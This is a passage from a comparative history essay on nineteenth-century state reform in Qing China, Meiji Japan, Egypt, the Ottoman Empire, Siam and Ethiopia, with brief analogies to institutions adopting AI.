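Elman thinks that the defeat has distorted the history of the thirty years before it. Until the 1880s, European and Japanese observers generally considered the yards at Jiangnan and Fuzhou more advanced than Yokosuka, Japan's main dockyard. Jiangnan's largest warship of 1872 had 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns, while Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, from 1887–88, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. Japanese officials also bought Jiangnan's scientific translations. Elman argues that after 1895 people on both sides judged the earlier decades by the war's outcome, so Japan seemed to have been winning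 since 1868 and China to have been failing since 1865. He prefers to treat the arsenals and schools as the beginnings of China's later industrial revolution.

Fung gives a good reason to be cautious about judging institutions by who wins a war. Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, but nobody concludes from this that Germany was the more politically modern country.

In 1974 the historian Paul Cohen objected to comparing China with Japan. The two countries had started from different points, he wrote, so historians should measure China by "internal points of reference" rather than by Japan's pace. By that standard, China changed a great deal between 1860 and 1894.

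Smith grants much of this in *Reflections on the Comparative Study of Modernization in China and Japan*, but replies that Chinese reformers made the comparison themselves. In 1872 Li was already warning that Japan had built iron factories and steamships, and asking whether China shouldn't plan for itself too. Smith's reply is persuasive, at least for defensive modernization, because Li had to sign the treaty in 1895 whether or not historians consider the comparison fair.

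Elman's evidence also fits premise 2 better than it may seem to. If China had the better dockyards in the 1870s and still lost, equipment wasn't its main weakness. Elman himself says China's lead in total output did not bring better organization or training. The dockyards also began to decline well before the war. Shipbuilding at Jiangnan slowed sharply after 1876 and ended in 1885, and Fuzhou's funding was shrinking from 1880. Ho Qi and Hu Liyuan were complaining in the mid-1880s, before the defeat, that Li concentrated on the navy when reforming the internal administration was more urgent.

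The objection is partly right, because the new tools did help. With them, the Qing put down huge rebellions, reconquered Xinjiang in the northwest and won a land victory over the French. Adopting tools was enough against some opponents, but not against Japan, which had also changed its institutions.

### Deep reform, too late

The defeat discredited the idea that China needed only Western equipment. Kang Youwei, a scholar who admired Japan's reforms, told the court that further superficial changes would fail, as self-strengthening had. He wanted a constitution, a parliament under a strong emperor, and modern schools. In 1898 the young Guangxu Emperor made Kang his principal adviser and announced sweeping reforms. After 103 days, conservatives around Empress Dowager Cixi, the emperor's aunt, staged a coup. Kang fled to Japan. The conservatives put the emperor under house arrest, executed several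 reformers and reversed most of the reforms, though the new Peking University survived.

Two years later, foreign armies occupied Beijing after the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners that the court had supported. This weakened the conservatives, and in January 1901 Cixi herself called for reform. Her New Policies went further than anything Li had attempted. The government reorganized the army from 1901 and began revising the laws in 1902. It abolished the examinations in 1905 and replaced the old ministries in 1906. In 1908 it published a plan for a constitution modelled on Japan's, with a national assembly to meet in 1916. In the meantime it set up provincial assemblies.

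In 1909 the Qing government finally turned to provincial finance. Finance Ministry appointees would supervise new bureaus in the provinces, and proper salaries would replace unofficial fees. Thirty years earlier, a system like this might have kept the Fuzhou shipyard running.

The dynasty never got to use it. In October 1911 soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, in central China, and provincial assemblies took the opportunity to declare independence from Beijing. The last emperor abdicated in February 1912.

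The reforms contributed to this. The examinations had tied ambitious provincial families to the court, because only Beijing could give them rank. Haym and Motin call the examinations one of the few means of influence the central government still had over provincial elites. After the court abolished them in 1905, those families had much less reason to please it. A national assembly might have given them a new reason, but it was eleven years away. Meanwhile, the provincial assemblies gave them a lawful place to meet and some claim to speak for their provinces.

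The financial reform threatened the incomes of the officials who had to carry it out, and the court could no longer rely on the army to make them obey. An earlier government could have used the old system's prestige to push through the new one. By 1909 the Qing had lost much of that prestige through military defeats, and many Chinese resented the Manchus as foreigners. Cixi and the emperor had both died the year before.

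The dynasty might have fallen even without the reforms. Provincial armies had been weakening it since the 1850s, and the Boxer defeat alone could have brought it down. A single case isn't enough to separate these causes. But the order of events matters for premise 3, which says that institutions can restructure in time. Institutions have to restructure before a rival gets too far ahead. The Qing also faced an earlier deadline, because a government has to begin deep reform while the people who must carry it out still have reasons to obey.

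## Meiji Japan: rebuilding the state in two decades

In 1850 Japan looked like a worse candidate for reform than China, which at least had a central bureaucracy. Some 260 lords, or daimyo, each ran a domain with its own army, taxes and laws. The strongest lord, the shogun, came from the Tokugawa family and directly ruled about 15 percent of the country. Koyama and colleagues point out that he had no right to tax the other domains, and that Japan had no central treasury or army. The emperor in Kyoto was a figurehead.

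By 1890 Japan had a conscript army, a national land tax, a school system, a constitution and a parliament. It is the standard case of institutional reform because in about twenty years a new government changed who ruled, who fought and who paid taxes. This makes it the strongest candidate to support premise 3, that institutions can restructure in time.

The old order began to break down in 1853, when Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government signed treaties that gave up Japan's right to set tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese law. Many samurai, the hereditary warriors who staffed the domains' governments, thought this was surrender. In January 1868 activists from two western domains, Satsuma and Choshu, seized power in the emperor's name and then defeated the shogun's forces in a civil war. Historians call this change of regime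 the Meiji Restoration, after the emperor.

### The order of the reforms

The new leaders controlled the court, but the domains still had their own soldiers and revenue. In 1869 the daimyo surrendered the registers of their land and people to the emperor and became officials of his government. Most went on running the same domains, so daily life changed little. But the surrender broke the bond of loyalty between lords and their vassals, as Haym and Motin stress. The government could also remove the daimyo much more easily now that they were officials.

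In 1871 the government dismissed the daimyo, abolished their domains and replaced the domains with prefectures under governors it appointed. Okubo Toshimichi, a Satsuma samurai and one of the regime's leaders, expected the daimyo to resist, so the government first brought troops from Satsuma, Choshu and Tosa, an allied domain, under the court's command. Nobody fought. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) attributes this to the domains' debts. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, about a fifth owed more than three years' revenue, and many lords were glad to hand the debt to somebody else.

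With the domains gone, the government could make rules for the whole country, and it quickly made several. The Education Order of 1872 set up a national school system, and primary enrolment reached 95 percent by 1900. The conscription law of 1873 made men of every class liable for military service, so the army no longer depended on samurai.

A new land tax paid for much of this. The government had few other options, because the treaties left it almost no room to raise tariffs, taxes on commerce might have held back industry, and its leaders feared that Japan would lose its independence if it borrowed abroad. Under the shogunate, village headmen had administered the old land tax and had also led protests against it. The reform made individuals the legal owners of land and taxed each of them directly. This gave the government a steady income and took away peasants' usual way of contesting what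 they owed.

Hereditary stipends for the samurai still took up between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. In 1876 the government forced the samurai to accept interest-bearing bonds instead. Basco and Tang report in *The Samurai Bond* that yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the conversion. The holders of the largest stipends lost about 75 percent of their income. The poorest samurai lost almost nothing in 1876, but earlier cuts had already shrunk their stipends, and for most families the interest was too little to live on.

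A revised banking law also let national banks count the bonds as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. Samurai and nobles supplied 76 percent of the banks' capital in 1879, but only 27 percent of the bonds by value went into national banks. Basco and Tang find that the bonds helped move activity from farming into services in places with railways, but had little effect on the average prefecture's overall growth.

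The constitution came last, in 1889. It gave the emperor wide executive and legislative powers, and in practice a small group from Satsuma and Choshu continued to steer policy. Still, it created a parliament, which opened in 1890 and gave landlords and some of the old elite a legal role in national politics. The government also hoped the constitution would impress Western countries, whose consent it needed to revise the treaties.

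The order of the reforms mattered. The government had troops before it abolished the domains, and conscripts and a national tax before it took away the samurai's income. The Qing did the reverse, abolishing the examinations eleven years before a national assembly was due to meet.

### Elite redeployment

A reforming government needs money and posts that the old elite holds, but stripping the elite of its privileges risks a rebellion. Many authoritarian governments therefore buy elites off with pensions, monopolies or offices that require little work. This may keep the peace, but the continuing payments go to people who produce little and leave less money for schools or railways.

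Yamada argues that Japan's new leaders used another approach, which he calls elite redeployment. They abolished the whole elite's privileges by law, with an army ready in case of resistance. Then they gave members with money or skills places in offices, schools, banks and firms that the country needed anyway.

The money came mainly from the daimyo. They kept their private fortunes, received pensions, and joined a new peerage based in Tokyo. In 1877 their wealth went into the new Fifteenth National Bank, which people called the nobles' bank. It financed railways and textile mills. Japan's leaders had banned foreign investment in private industry, and many merchants were wary of machinery they didn't understand, so the daimyo supplied capital that was otherwise scarce. This also seems to have encouraged commoners to invest.

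The samurai supplied skills the new state needed, especially experience of local government. About 30 percent of them found work in the new state, and at first they held nearly 80 percent of public posts, although there were far fewer posts than before. Others opened private schools, most of which the state later took over. Until 1890 the government also lent money to samurai who wanted to start businesses. One survey of 342 state-supported projects found that 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly and the rest had mixed results.

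The government deliberately helped some men more than others. In Yamada's account, its leaders reasoned that a serious rebellion needs people who can organize and pay for it, and that the remaining samurai would be much less dangerous without them. The new jobs also separated men from their old lords and colleagues, which made it harder for them to act together. Because the future was uncertain, a salaried post appealed even to men who had just lost a hereditary income.

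The Meiji government also bought elites off to some extent. The daimyo's pensions were payoffs, and so in part were the bonds and business loans. But the government finished redeeming the samurai's bonds in 1906, after which their grandchildren had no claim on the treasury. It also made a more ordinary bargain with landlords, giving them secure property rights and, in 1877, a lower land tax, partly so that they wouldn't support samurai rebels.

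The old elite did well under the new system for decades. Kumanomido, Otani and Takayasu (2025), in *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan*, studied directories of prominent people. Former samurai and their families made up about 5 percent of the population but 39 percent of those listed in 1903, and still 10 percent in 1939. These percentages overstate their decline. The number of samurai listed rose, but the directory grew from about 2,900 names to more than 54,000 and began to include less prominent people.

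Redeployment worked partly because a growing state and economy needed educated people. An institution that reorganized around AI might have few new posts to offer its displaced managers, which would leave it with the older choice of paying them off or fighting them.

### Hiring foreign experts and replacing them

*Imitation Game* (Laksmana, 2019) describes how Japan's leaders compared Western countries field by field and chose what looked best in each, partly to avoid depending on a single foreign power. The navy followed Britain, while the army followed France at first and later moved towards Germany. From 1871 to 1873 the Iwakura mission, made up of 49 officials including some of the most powerful men in the government, toured the United States and Europe. Its members divided up subjects such as politics, trade and military technology, and visited arsenals, shipyards and barracks.

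The government also needed people who could teach these things immediately. The shogunate had employed at least 200 foreigners between 1854 and 1868, but they remained under the protection of their own governments, which could use them to put pressure on Japan. The Meiji government switched to individual contracts and standardized the rules in the early 1870s. By 1878 Japanese officials directed every project that employed foreigners.

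Some of the early recruits were bad. Ito Hirobumi, one of the regime's founders, later complained that foreigners had passed off as experts men who "really knew next to nothing" about their subjects. Historians disagree widely about how many recruits came, partly because some counts include Chinese labourers. Meiji-Portraits' *Unknown persons with names in Japanese writing* reports that one register of people hired before 1889 includes 1,940 Europeans and Americans. The recruits often earned double the American average for similar positions. In 1876–77 the government spent about 2.3 percent of its ordinary budget on foreign advisers and trainers.

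Western advisers were expensive, which was a good reason to replace them. In August 1874 Endo, an official at the Japan Mint, ended the contracts of many of them because Japanese engineers had learned the work, according to *Meiji Modernizers*. The Yokosuka dockyard dismissed its French naval architects in 1876. By 1882 the navy had dismissed all its foreign instructors except language teachers.

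Some of their replacements were students the government had sent abroad. Three young men, for example, left for the United States in July 1875 to study teacher training, according to a history by MEXT, Japan's education ministry. Others trained at home. *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024) follows the graduates of the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo, which opened in 1873 to train replacements for costly foreign engineers.

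Critics objected that Japan had no industry for these students to work in. Yamao Yozo, who led the project, answered that "if you create people, they will find industry." For years the critics seemed to be right. The first 23 students graduated in 1879, just as budget cuts hit the ministry that had planned to employ them. Few private companies could afford an engineer, and many people looked down on manufacturing. In 1880 Japan had 86 engineers, all in public jobs, and by 1890 it still had fewer than 500.

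Private demand for engineers caught up only during the industrial booms that began in 1886. If the government had waited for it, Japan would have had to keep hiring foreigners or do without engineers. An institution that hands skilled work to AI could later replace the AI with its own people, as Japan replaced its foreign experts, only if it kept training people for work that AI already did more cheaply.

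### Who paid for the reforms

In 1873 and 1874 peasants in several places revolted against the land tax, conscription and the new schools. Some had heard that the government was extracting people's blood and sending it along the telegraph lines for foreigners to drink. The government crushed the revolts brutally. Popular suspicion of foreign technology was common in both Japan and China, so it doesn't explain why Japan reformed and China didn't. Koyama and colleagues note that Japan's leaders were more resolute in overriding it.

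Most landholders benefited from the new tax, but small owners lost, and tenants faced landlords whom the government had strengthened. In the 1880s, deflationary policy made debts harder to repay. Many middling owners lost land they had mortgaged, and poor tenants rebelled. The government responded by drawing closer to the large landlords, first in local councils and later in party politics.

Many samurai also lost out. Yamada cites an estimate that only slightly more than half of their households eventually found income from state employment or business. Some lost their bonds in speculation, and farming was rarely an option because other people already owned most of the good land. Four major samurai revolts broke out within a year of the decision to end the stipends.

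The last and largest samurai revolt was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, which the new conscript army defeated. Its leader, Saigo Takamori, had helped overthrow the shogunate but left the government after losing an argument over whether to invade Korea. Koyama and colleagues' timeline puts his army at 80,000 samurai, while Yamada, drawing on Japanese research into the end of the samurai class, gives more than 30,000. The lower figure seems more likely. Japan had about 400,000 samurai households, so 80,000 rebels would have meant about one for every five households. That is hard to reconcile with Yamada's finding that the vast majority of samurai neither joined nor supported the revolts.

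The political harm lasted longer. Japan had no national parliament for the first 22 years after the Restoration, and historians generally regard Okubo's period in charge, from 1873 until his assassination in 1878, as more despotic than the years before and after. In the 1880s, schools moved away from translated Western textbooks and taught children their duty to the nation and the emperor. The army's General Staff answered directly to the emperor from 1878, which later made it hard for civilian politicians to restrain the generals.

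Foreign conquest was partly in keeping with the reformers' aims. In 1887 the politician Inoue Kaoru wanted Japan to become "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia." Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and later annexed Korea.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson nevertheless present the Restoration as a move towards inclusive institutions, meaning ones that open political and economic life to many people. The historian Peer Vries calls this extremely naive. Koyama (2020), reviewing Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence*, suggests that Acemoglu and Robinson only meant that the new state was more inclusive than the old one. That weaker claim is reasonable, since commoners could now own land securely and compete for posts. But it offers only limited comfort about premise 4, because the people who gained these rights had little say in how the state used its new strength.

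### Policy, inheritance and luck

Counting from the arrival of the American ships, Japan's rebuilding took closer to four decades than two, although it is commonly taken to show that determined leaders can rebuild a country within a generation. The work began well before 1868. In 1862 the shogunate began forming Western-style infantry, cavalry and artillery units, and in 1866 it brought in French instructors, though they trained only about 250 men. It had also approved a plan for the country's first railway. The historian W. G. Beasley described the shogunate's programme as a blueprint for what the Meiji government did later.

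Some domains had started even earlier. Satsuma grew rich on sugar and illicit trade with China, and Choshu on its position along the main shipping routes. Their finances had forced the lords to rely on capable low-ranking samurai, who gained years of experience making policy without the status that normally went with it. Yamada thinks men like these led the Restoration, though Haym and Motin place several of the leaders higher in the samurai class. Western ships bombarded both domains in 1863–64. Choshu went on to build military units that took in men of all classes, and one of its commanders later used them as a model for national conscription.

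Other domains failed. Mito began reforming early, but its senior samurai felt threatened, removed the lord and reversed the reforms. Many more only occasionally cut spending, and they accumulated debt. Japan was divided among some 260 domain governments, which could try different policies, and the civil war put people from two of the most successful in charge of the rest. That looks more like selection than a country learning from its rivals, and a single large institution can't easily reproduce it.

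Japan under the shoguns also left the Meiji leaders busy markets, large towns and high literacy for its time, as Vries and Koyama both emphasize. Vries doubts that these advantages would have led to modern growth without a centralized state, and attributes the change to the Japanese state's desire to develop the country. Koyama finds this explanation unhelpful, because Li Hongzhang also wanted to develop China but lacked the power to override people who benefited from the existing arrangements.

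Japan's reformers got that power through a coup that might easily not have happened. In late 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, returned his authority to the emperor, expecting to remain the most influential member of a new council of lords. Other major lords supported the idea. If this arrangement had lasted, the lords would probably have been able to veto the abolition of their own domains. Activists from Satsuma and Choshu prevented this by seizing the court and then winning the war that followed.

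The new leaders were also fortunate in their opponents. The emperors had been politically marginal for centuries and owed the lords almost nothing, so the new leaders could use the emperor's authority against the lords. Most samurai had salaries rather than estates, and a government can cancel a salary much more easily than it can confiscate land. The rebels of the 1870s came from different domains and never coordinated. Japan fought no war against another state until 1894, so the government could put down revolts without also fighting a foreign army.

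This does not make policy unimportant, but it is hard to tell which policies mattered. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) point out in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that the government had introduced most of its major reforms by 1875, yet manufactured goods remained at around a quarter of exports until 1883. Their share then rose to about 60 percent by 1896. The researchers also cite earlier work on financial markets, which found that only the land tax reform and the adoption of the gold standard clearly changed how investors saw Japan.

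Their own explanation is translation. Japanese had no words for most industrial technology, and translators needed to agree on new ones. The shogunate began work on dictionaries after the American ships arrived, and the Meiji government continued it. One translator combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make a word for "telegraph." Japanese writers coined about 100 new words a year before the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after a large English–Japanese dictionary appeared in 1871. At least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

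To test the idea, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely each industry's technical manuals resembled British patents, as a sign of how much the industry could learn from British technology. Exports grew about 12 percentage points faster per year in industries that scored one standard deviation higher. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the books did, and it was missing in poor countries that had few such books. Schools and railways would also have taken a decade or so to show results, so translation may not be the only cause. But those reforms don't so easily explain why exports grew fastest in the industries with the most to learn.

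Japan's leaders abolished the domains, rewrote the tax system and replaced the army in less than a decade, but the economy took almost another decade after 1875 to change. This affects what "in time" means in premise 3, because an institution facing a faster rival would have to survive that second period as well.

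## Cases that do not fit the simple lesson: the Ottomans, Egypt, Siam, Ethiopia and India

Egypt and Ethiopia do not fit the simple lesson that China and Japan suggest, which is that a state survived if it rebuilt its institutions and did not if it mainly bought weapons. Egypt's ruler rebuilt the army, the tax system and much of industry half a century before Japan's leaders did, but Britain later occupied the country anyway, which suggests that deep reform was not sufficient for survival. It may not have been necessary either, since Ethiopia changed far less and still destroyed an Italian army in 1896.

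### Egypt under Muhammad Ali

Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer from Macedonia, became governor of Egypt in 1805 after a revolt in Cairo forced the sultan to appoint him. Egypt was one of the richest Ottoman provinces, and he expected the sultan to take it back at the first opportunity. Fahmy (1998), in *The Nation and Its Deserters*, traces Egypt's new army to this fear.

Peasants were Muhammad Ali's last choice as soldiers. In 1811 he massacred the leaders of the mamluks, the caste of slave soldiers who had dominated Egypt. In 1815 he failed to subdue his rebellious Albanian troops, and in 1820 he sent an expedition to the Sudan to seize men. It gathered about 20,000, of whom only 3,000 survived. In February 1822 he ordered the conscription of about 4,000 peasants from Upper Egypt. French veterans of Napoleon's army trained their officers.

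Taxes and forced labour had already exhausted Egypt's countryside when conscription set off revolts in 1823 and 1824. More than 30,000 people joined the second. Muhammad Ali risked sending his new regiments into their soldiers' home provinces. The soldiers obeyed, and one regiment put down the revolt in two weeks, leaving 4,000 casualties. Within a decade the army had taken Syria, Crete and much of western Arabia. Schools, hospitals and factories opened mainly to serve the army.

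Command stayed with a Turkish-speaking elite. Muhammad Ali told a French visitor that he was copying the British in India, with "an army composed of Arabs ruled by Turkish officers." Arabic speakers could not rise above captain, and few rose that far. He even gave commissions to captured Ottoman soldiers, to the disgust of the Egyptians who had captured them. Fahmy uses this evidence against the nationalist view that the army taught peasants to think of themselves as Egyptians. It also shows a limit of the reform, which brought peasants into the army but did little to open its command to them.

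His financial reforms were more radical. *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?* (Panza and Williamson, 2013) describes how he abolished tax farming, in which private investors bought the right to collect a tax, and had the state collect land taxes itself. He also taxed religious endowments, which held about a fifth of the cultivable land. From 1812 the state became the only legal buyer of one major crop after another. It paid farmers little, sold abroad at much higher prices, and spent part of the profit on irrigation and factories. Textile mills got cotton and flax at the same low prices, and officials punished people whose cloth lacked a stamp marking it as Egyptian.

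By 1834 Egypt was tied with Spain for the fifth-most spindles per person in the world. One English visitor thought the mills wasted half their raw material, and some historians hesitate to call them industrialization because so few used water or steam power. Panza and Williamson reply that hand-driven machines made sense where labour was cheap. They conclude that the policies fostered industry while falling prices for European goods were ruining manufacturers in most poor countries. They do not judge whether this justified the losses to farmers, who earned less, and to town workers, whose real wages declined.

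In 1838 Britain and the sultan signed a trade convention that banned monopolies throughout the Ottoman Empire and set import duties at 3 percent. Muhammad Ali was by then seeking independence, and his army beat the sultan's. The European powers ordered him out of Syria, Crete and Arabia. When he refused, a British force landed at Beirut in September 1840 and defeated him. He kept Egypt, with the right to pass it to his descendants, but he began to relax his economic controls, and they disappeared after his death in 1849.

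Egypt's reforms made it strong enough to defeat the Ottomans but not to resist Britain. They may even have made British intervention more likely, because a strong Egypt threatened to break up the Ottoman Empire, which Britain wanted to keep intact. Japan was fortunate to do most of its rebuilding before it alarmed a power as strong as Britain. For a weak state, reform may be most dangerous once the state is strong enough to worry the established powers but still too weak to hold them off.

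### How borrowing cost Egypt its independence

Muhammad Ali's successors modernized largely on credit. The government issued treasury bonds in 1858 to help pay for the Suez Canal and took its first state loan, £3.3 million, in 1862. Five more bond issues by 1867 raised the total by £18 million. The terms of an 1868 loan forbade new borrowing for five years, but the government borrowed again in 1872. It took its largest loan, £32 million, in 1873.

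Tunisia, another self-governing Ottoman province, followed the same course on a smaller scale. Its ruler, the bey, had promised legal equality and introduced a constitution, and he needed money for these reforms and for older debts. In 1863 he borrowed 35 million francs from a bank in Paris. He received about 30 million after fees and discounts, and had to repay 65 million over fifteen years. To raise the money, he doubled the poll tax and extended it to people who had never paid it. Tunisians rebelled in 1864. He suppressed the revolt but dropped the constitution on French advice, so the loan had helped end one of the reforms it was paying for. By 1867 yearly debt payments exceeded the government's whole tax revenue, and he defaulted.

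Egypt had more to pledge, so its government could borrow for longer. Lenders took another source of revenue as security for each new loan, such as a province's land revenue, the salt tax or the income of the railways. By 1873 the government had pledged almost all its general revenue. Some loans were also secured on the private estates of the khedive, Egypt's ruler. In October 1875 the Ottoman government partly defaulted, which frightened investors away from Egypt too. The khedive sold his shares in the Suez Canal, about 45 percent of the total, to the British government for some £4 million. The money lasted until April 1876, when he suspended payments on a debt of about £91 million.

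The foreign officials responsible for securing repayment gained power in stages. In May 1876 the Egyptian government set up a debt office whose foreign commissioners received the pledged taxes directly, and it promised not to change those taxes or borrow again without their consent. In November it accepted two controllers-general, one British and one French, to oversee its revenue and accounts. The same settlement reduced the main debt to £59 million, with annual payments of about £4.1 million, covering 6 percent interest and 1 percent towards the principal. In 1878 a Briton took over the finance ministry and a Frenchman the ministry of public works. The khedive, Ismail, backed protests against the foreign ministers and replaced them with a cabinet of Egyptians. The European powers then pressed the sultan to replace Ismail with his son.

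A lender with a claim on the salt tax will want to know that officials collect it honestly, then that the government won't cut it, and then that the rest of the budget leaves enough to keep the country running. Each demand is reasonable for a creditor and leads to the next, but together they amount to governing the country.

The creditors' spending cuts helped bring on the final crisis. Military cuts put officers out of work, landowners feared higher taxes, and officials resented the Europeans taking posts in the civil service. In 1881 these groups united behind an army colonel, Ahmad Urabi. After rioters attacked Europeans in Alexandria, Britain invaded in 1882 and defeated the Egyptian army in September. The khedive kept his throne, but the British consul-general ran the country.

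Default did not usually end this way. Argentina, Portugal and Brazil all defaulted in the 1890s without becoming colonies. Where debt gave foreign governments a role in the administration, their strategic interests determined whether they stayed. Egypt had the Suez Canal, and Tunisia bordered French Algeria. Having creditors from several countries delayed annexation, because each government stopped the others from taking sole control. That protection ended in Tunisia once Britain accepted French dominance there at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, and French troops arrived three years later.

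### The Ottoman Empire after the Janissaries

The Ottoman Empire had been under military pressure far longer than Egypt or Japan. It had powerful enemies on several sides, and European armies were taking its territory by the 1680s. Yet the sultans began structural reform of the army only in 1826, much later than we would expect if competition reliably forced states to imitate their rivals.

Kadercan (2014), in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, rejects the common explanation that religion or a sense of superiority made the Ottomans slow to adopt European military methods, since they were willing to import European weapons and ally with Christian states. He blames the Janissaries, the permanent infantry corps that the sultans had created in the fourteenth century. To keep the corps loyal to themselves alone, the sultans recruited, trained and promoted its men in ways that bound them closely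 together. This made them excellent soldiers for two centuries. It also let them bargain collectively, and they blocked any reform that threatened their privileges, even in other parts of the army. European rulers mostly had no comparable corps until the later seventeenth century. Before then, they hired mercenaries and ambitious officers, who competed for the ruler's favour and so had reason to try new methods.

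Selim III tried to build a modern force alongside the Janissaries, and a revolt deposed him in 1807. In 1826 Mahmud II turned artillery on the Janissaries' barracks in Istanbul and abolished the corps. This removed the main obstacle to reform, but also much of his army. Russia attacked two years later, while the new troops were still training, and won. Egypt's army then beat the Ottomans twice in the 1830s. A government that dismantles a bad institution before its replacement works is vulnerable to its rivals in the meantime.

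A reforming state also has to find the money. According to *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010), the new-style army grew from about 2,000 men around 1800 to 120,000 in the late 1830s, and military spending took about half the budget. But the Ottoman treasury had long received only a small part of what people paid in taxes. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, explains that the state saw no need to centralize its taxes while conquest was bringing in revenue. In the eighteenth century, about two-thirds of net tax receipts went to tax farmers, financiers and senior officials. Mahmud made up part of the shortfall by debasing the currency. Between 1808 and 1839 the coinage lost more than 80 percent of its silver, and prices rose more than fivefold.

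The next reforms, known as the Tanzimat, or "reorganization," went well beyond the army. Decrees in 1839 and 1856 promised all subjects secure property and regular taxation, whatever their religion. The government also tried to abolish tax farming and collect agricultural taxes itself. But it didn't have enough officials in the provinces, so revenue collapsed and it had to bring the tax farmers back.

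After that the Ottoman state gained control more slowly, and central revenue rose sharply over the century. Private tax collectors never quite disappeared. Ozbek argues that they were part of how the state centralized its finances, and that definitions of a modern fiscal state based on countries such as Japan are too narrow to fit it. That objection is reasonable, but a broader definition doesn't change how much money the sultan had for his army.

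Karaman and Pamuk think the extra revenue helped keep the empire together until the First World War. But although the Ottoman government was taking a larger share of its people's income than before, its rivals were still pulling ahead. Many European states had centralized their taxes in the eighteenth century or earlier, and by the time the Ottomans did so, those states had fast-growing economies to tax.

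The Ottomans covered the gap with loans, as Egypt did. They first borrowed in Europe in 1854, during the Crimean War, and spent most of what they borrowed over the next two decades on the military. They stopped payments in 1876. In 1881, after years of negotiation, the creditors agreed to halve the nominal debt, and in return the government handed over large sources of revenue to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, a body that represented foreign bondholders. It remained in place until the First World War and in its last decades collected about 2 percent of the empire's GDP.

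Historians disagree about how much control the government had lost. Şen, in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, presents the administration as a semi-autonomous part of the Ottoman system of government and denies that foreigners simply imposed it. *Leveraging Foreign Control* goes further and argues that Istanbul cooperated partly because the arrangement helped it contain powerful people in the provinces, which it had been trying to do since 1826. The empire also regained its credit without becoming a colony, unlike Egypt and Tunisia. Even so, a government that needed its creditors' help to control its own provinces was in a weak position, and it could no longer spend the taxes it had ceded on schools or regiments.

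The Ottoman Empire lost most of its Balkan territory by 1913 and its Arab provinces in the First World War, and it ended in 1922. Its army officers and administrators then helped found the Turkish Republic, which kept Anatolia. Esenbel reports that Ward and Rustow's comparison of Turkey with Japan dated Turkey's decisive period to 1908–28, forty years after Japan's. So the same reforms failed to save the empire but arguably helped save its largest successor. Esenbel also suggests that Ottoman statesmen expected Western institutions to complement their own, whereas Japan's leaders set out to replace theirs.

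### Siam: a buffer that also reformed

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British possessions in Burma and Malaya and French ones in Indochina. An 1855 treaty with Britain limited Siam's import duties to 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. Chenpitayaton (2014), in *Culture and Defensive Modernization in Thailand, 1855-1932*, warns against giving Siam's rulers all the credit for keeping the country independent, and also against treating it as a passive outpost of the world economy.

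King Chulalongkorn of Siam, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, first tried to take control of government finances in the 1870s. Older nobles resisted, so he slowed down and waited for many of them to retire or die. In 1892 he reorganized the government into twelve ministries. The interior ministry then replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials who answered to Bangkok, and state revenue more than doubled in about ten years. He abolished slavery and compulsory labour in stages and introduced conscription in 1905. The government suppressed revolts in the north and northeast in 1901–02.

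Siam did rebuild its state, though more narrowly than Japan. The king kept absolute power, his brothers ran important ministries, and there was no parliament. He was also careful about foreign staff and loans. His general adviser was Belgian, Danes held senior posts in the navy, and Britons and Germans worked in other departments, so no single great power could supply or withdraw them all. Siam took its first foreign loan only in 1905.

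None of this kept the French out. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River and anchored at Bangkok. Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong. By 1909 it had also ceded western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain.

*Military Reform in Siam* (Charney 2024) argues that the decisive factor in preserving independence was a strong military that could eventually run the country itself, as it did in the 1930s. It contrasts Siam with Abyssinia (Ethiopia) and Hawaii, where traditional courts weakened the army's autonomy. Siam invested heavily in training officers, at home and in Europe, and opened some careers to peasants and minor nobles. But the dates do not support the argument for the 1890s. In January 1896 Britain and France agreed not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the centre of the kingdom, because each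 preferred a neutral country to a border with the other. Siam's forts had failed to stop two gunboats less than three years earlier, and the country did not have national conscription until nine years after the agreement.

Siam's administrative reforms may have helped it more than its army did. A government that kept order and took responsibility for its provinces gave its neighbours fewer excuses to intervene, and it could give up outlying territory without collapsing. Siam also needed the rivalry between Britain and France, which it had done nothing to create.

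### Ethiopia: forty years on imported rifles

Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, bought rifles from French and Russian suppliers and even from Italy. He paid for them mostly out of tribute and trade in ivory, gold, coffee and slaves, much of which came from lands his armies had conquered in the south. His government changed little. Provincial lords raised their own troops and brought them when the emperor called, and peasants fed the soldiers. He had no general staff and no national tax system like Meiji Japan's.

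Italy held Eritrea, on the coast, and claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia, citing a treaty whose Italian and Amharic versions differed. In the war that followed, Menelik assembled roughly 100,000 men, most of them with firearms. An Italian army of fewer than 18,000, including Eritrean troops, attacked them near Adwa on March 1, 1896. Its columns lost touch with each other as they advanced, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them one by one. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October.

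Adwa is strong evidence that tools can sometimes be enough, though Menelik needed more than rifles. He had persuaded rival lords to fight together, something the Qing fleets had failed to do a year earlier. He was also lucky. His army had no supply service, had stripped the surrounding countryside and was running out of food. It might have had to disperse within days if the Italian government had not been pressing its general for a victory.

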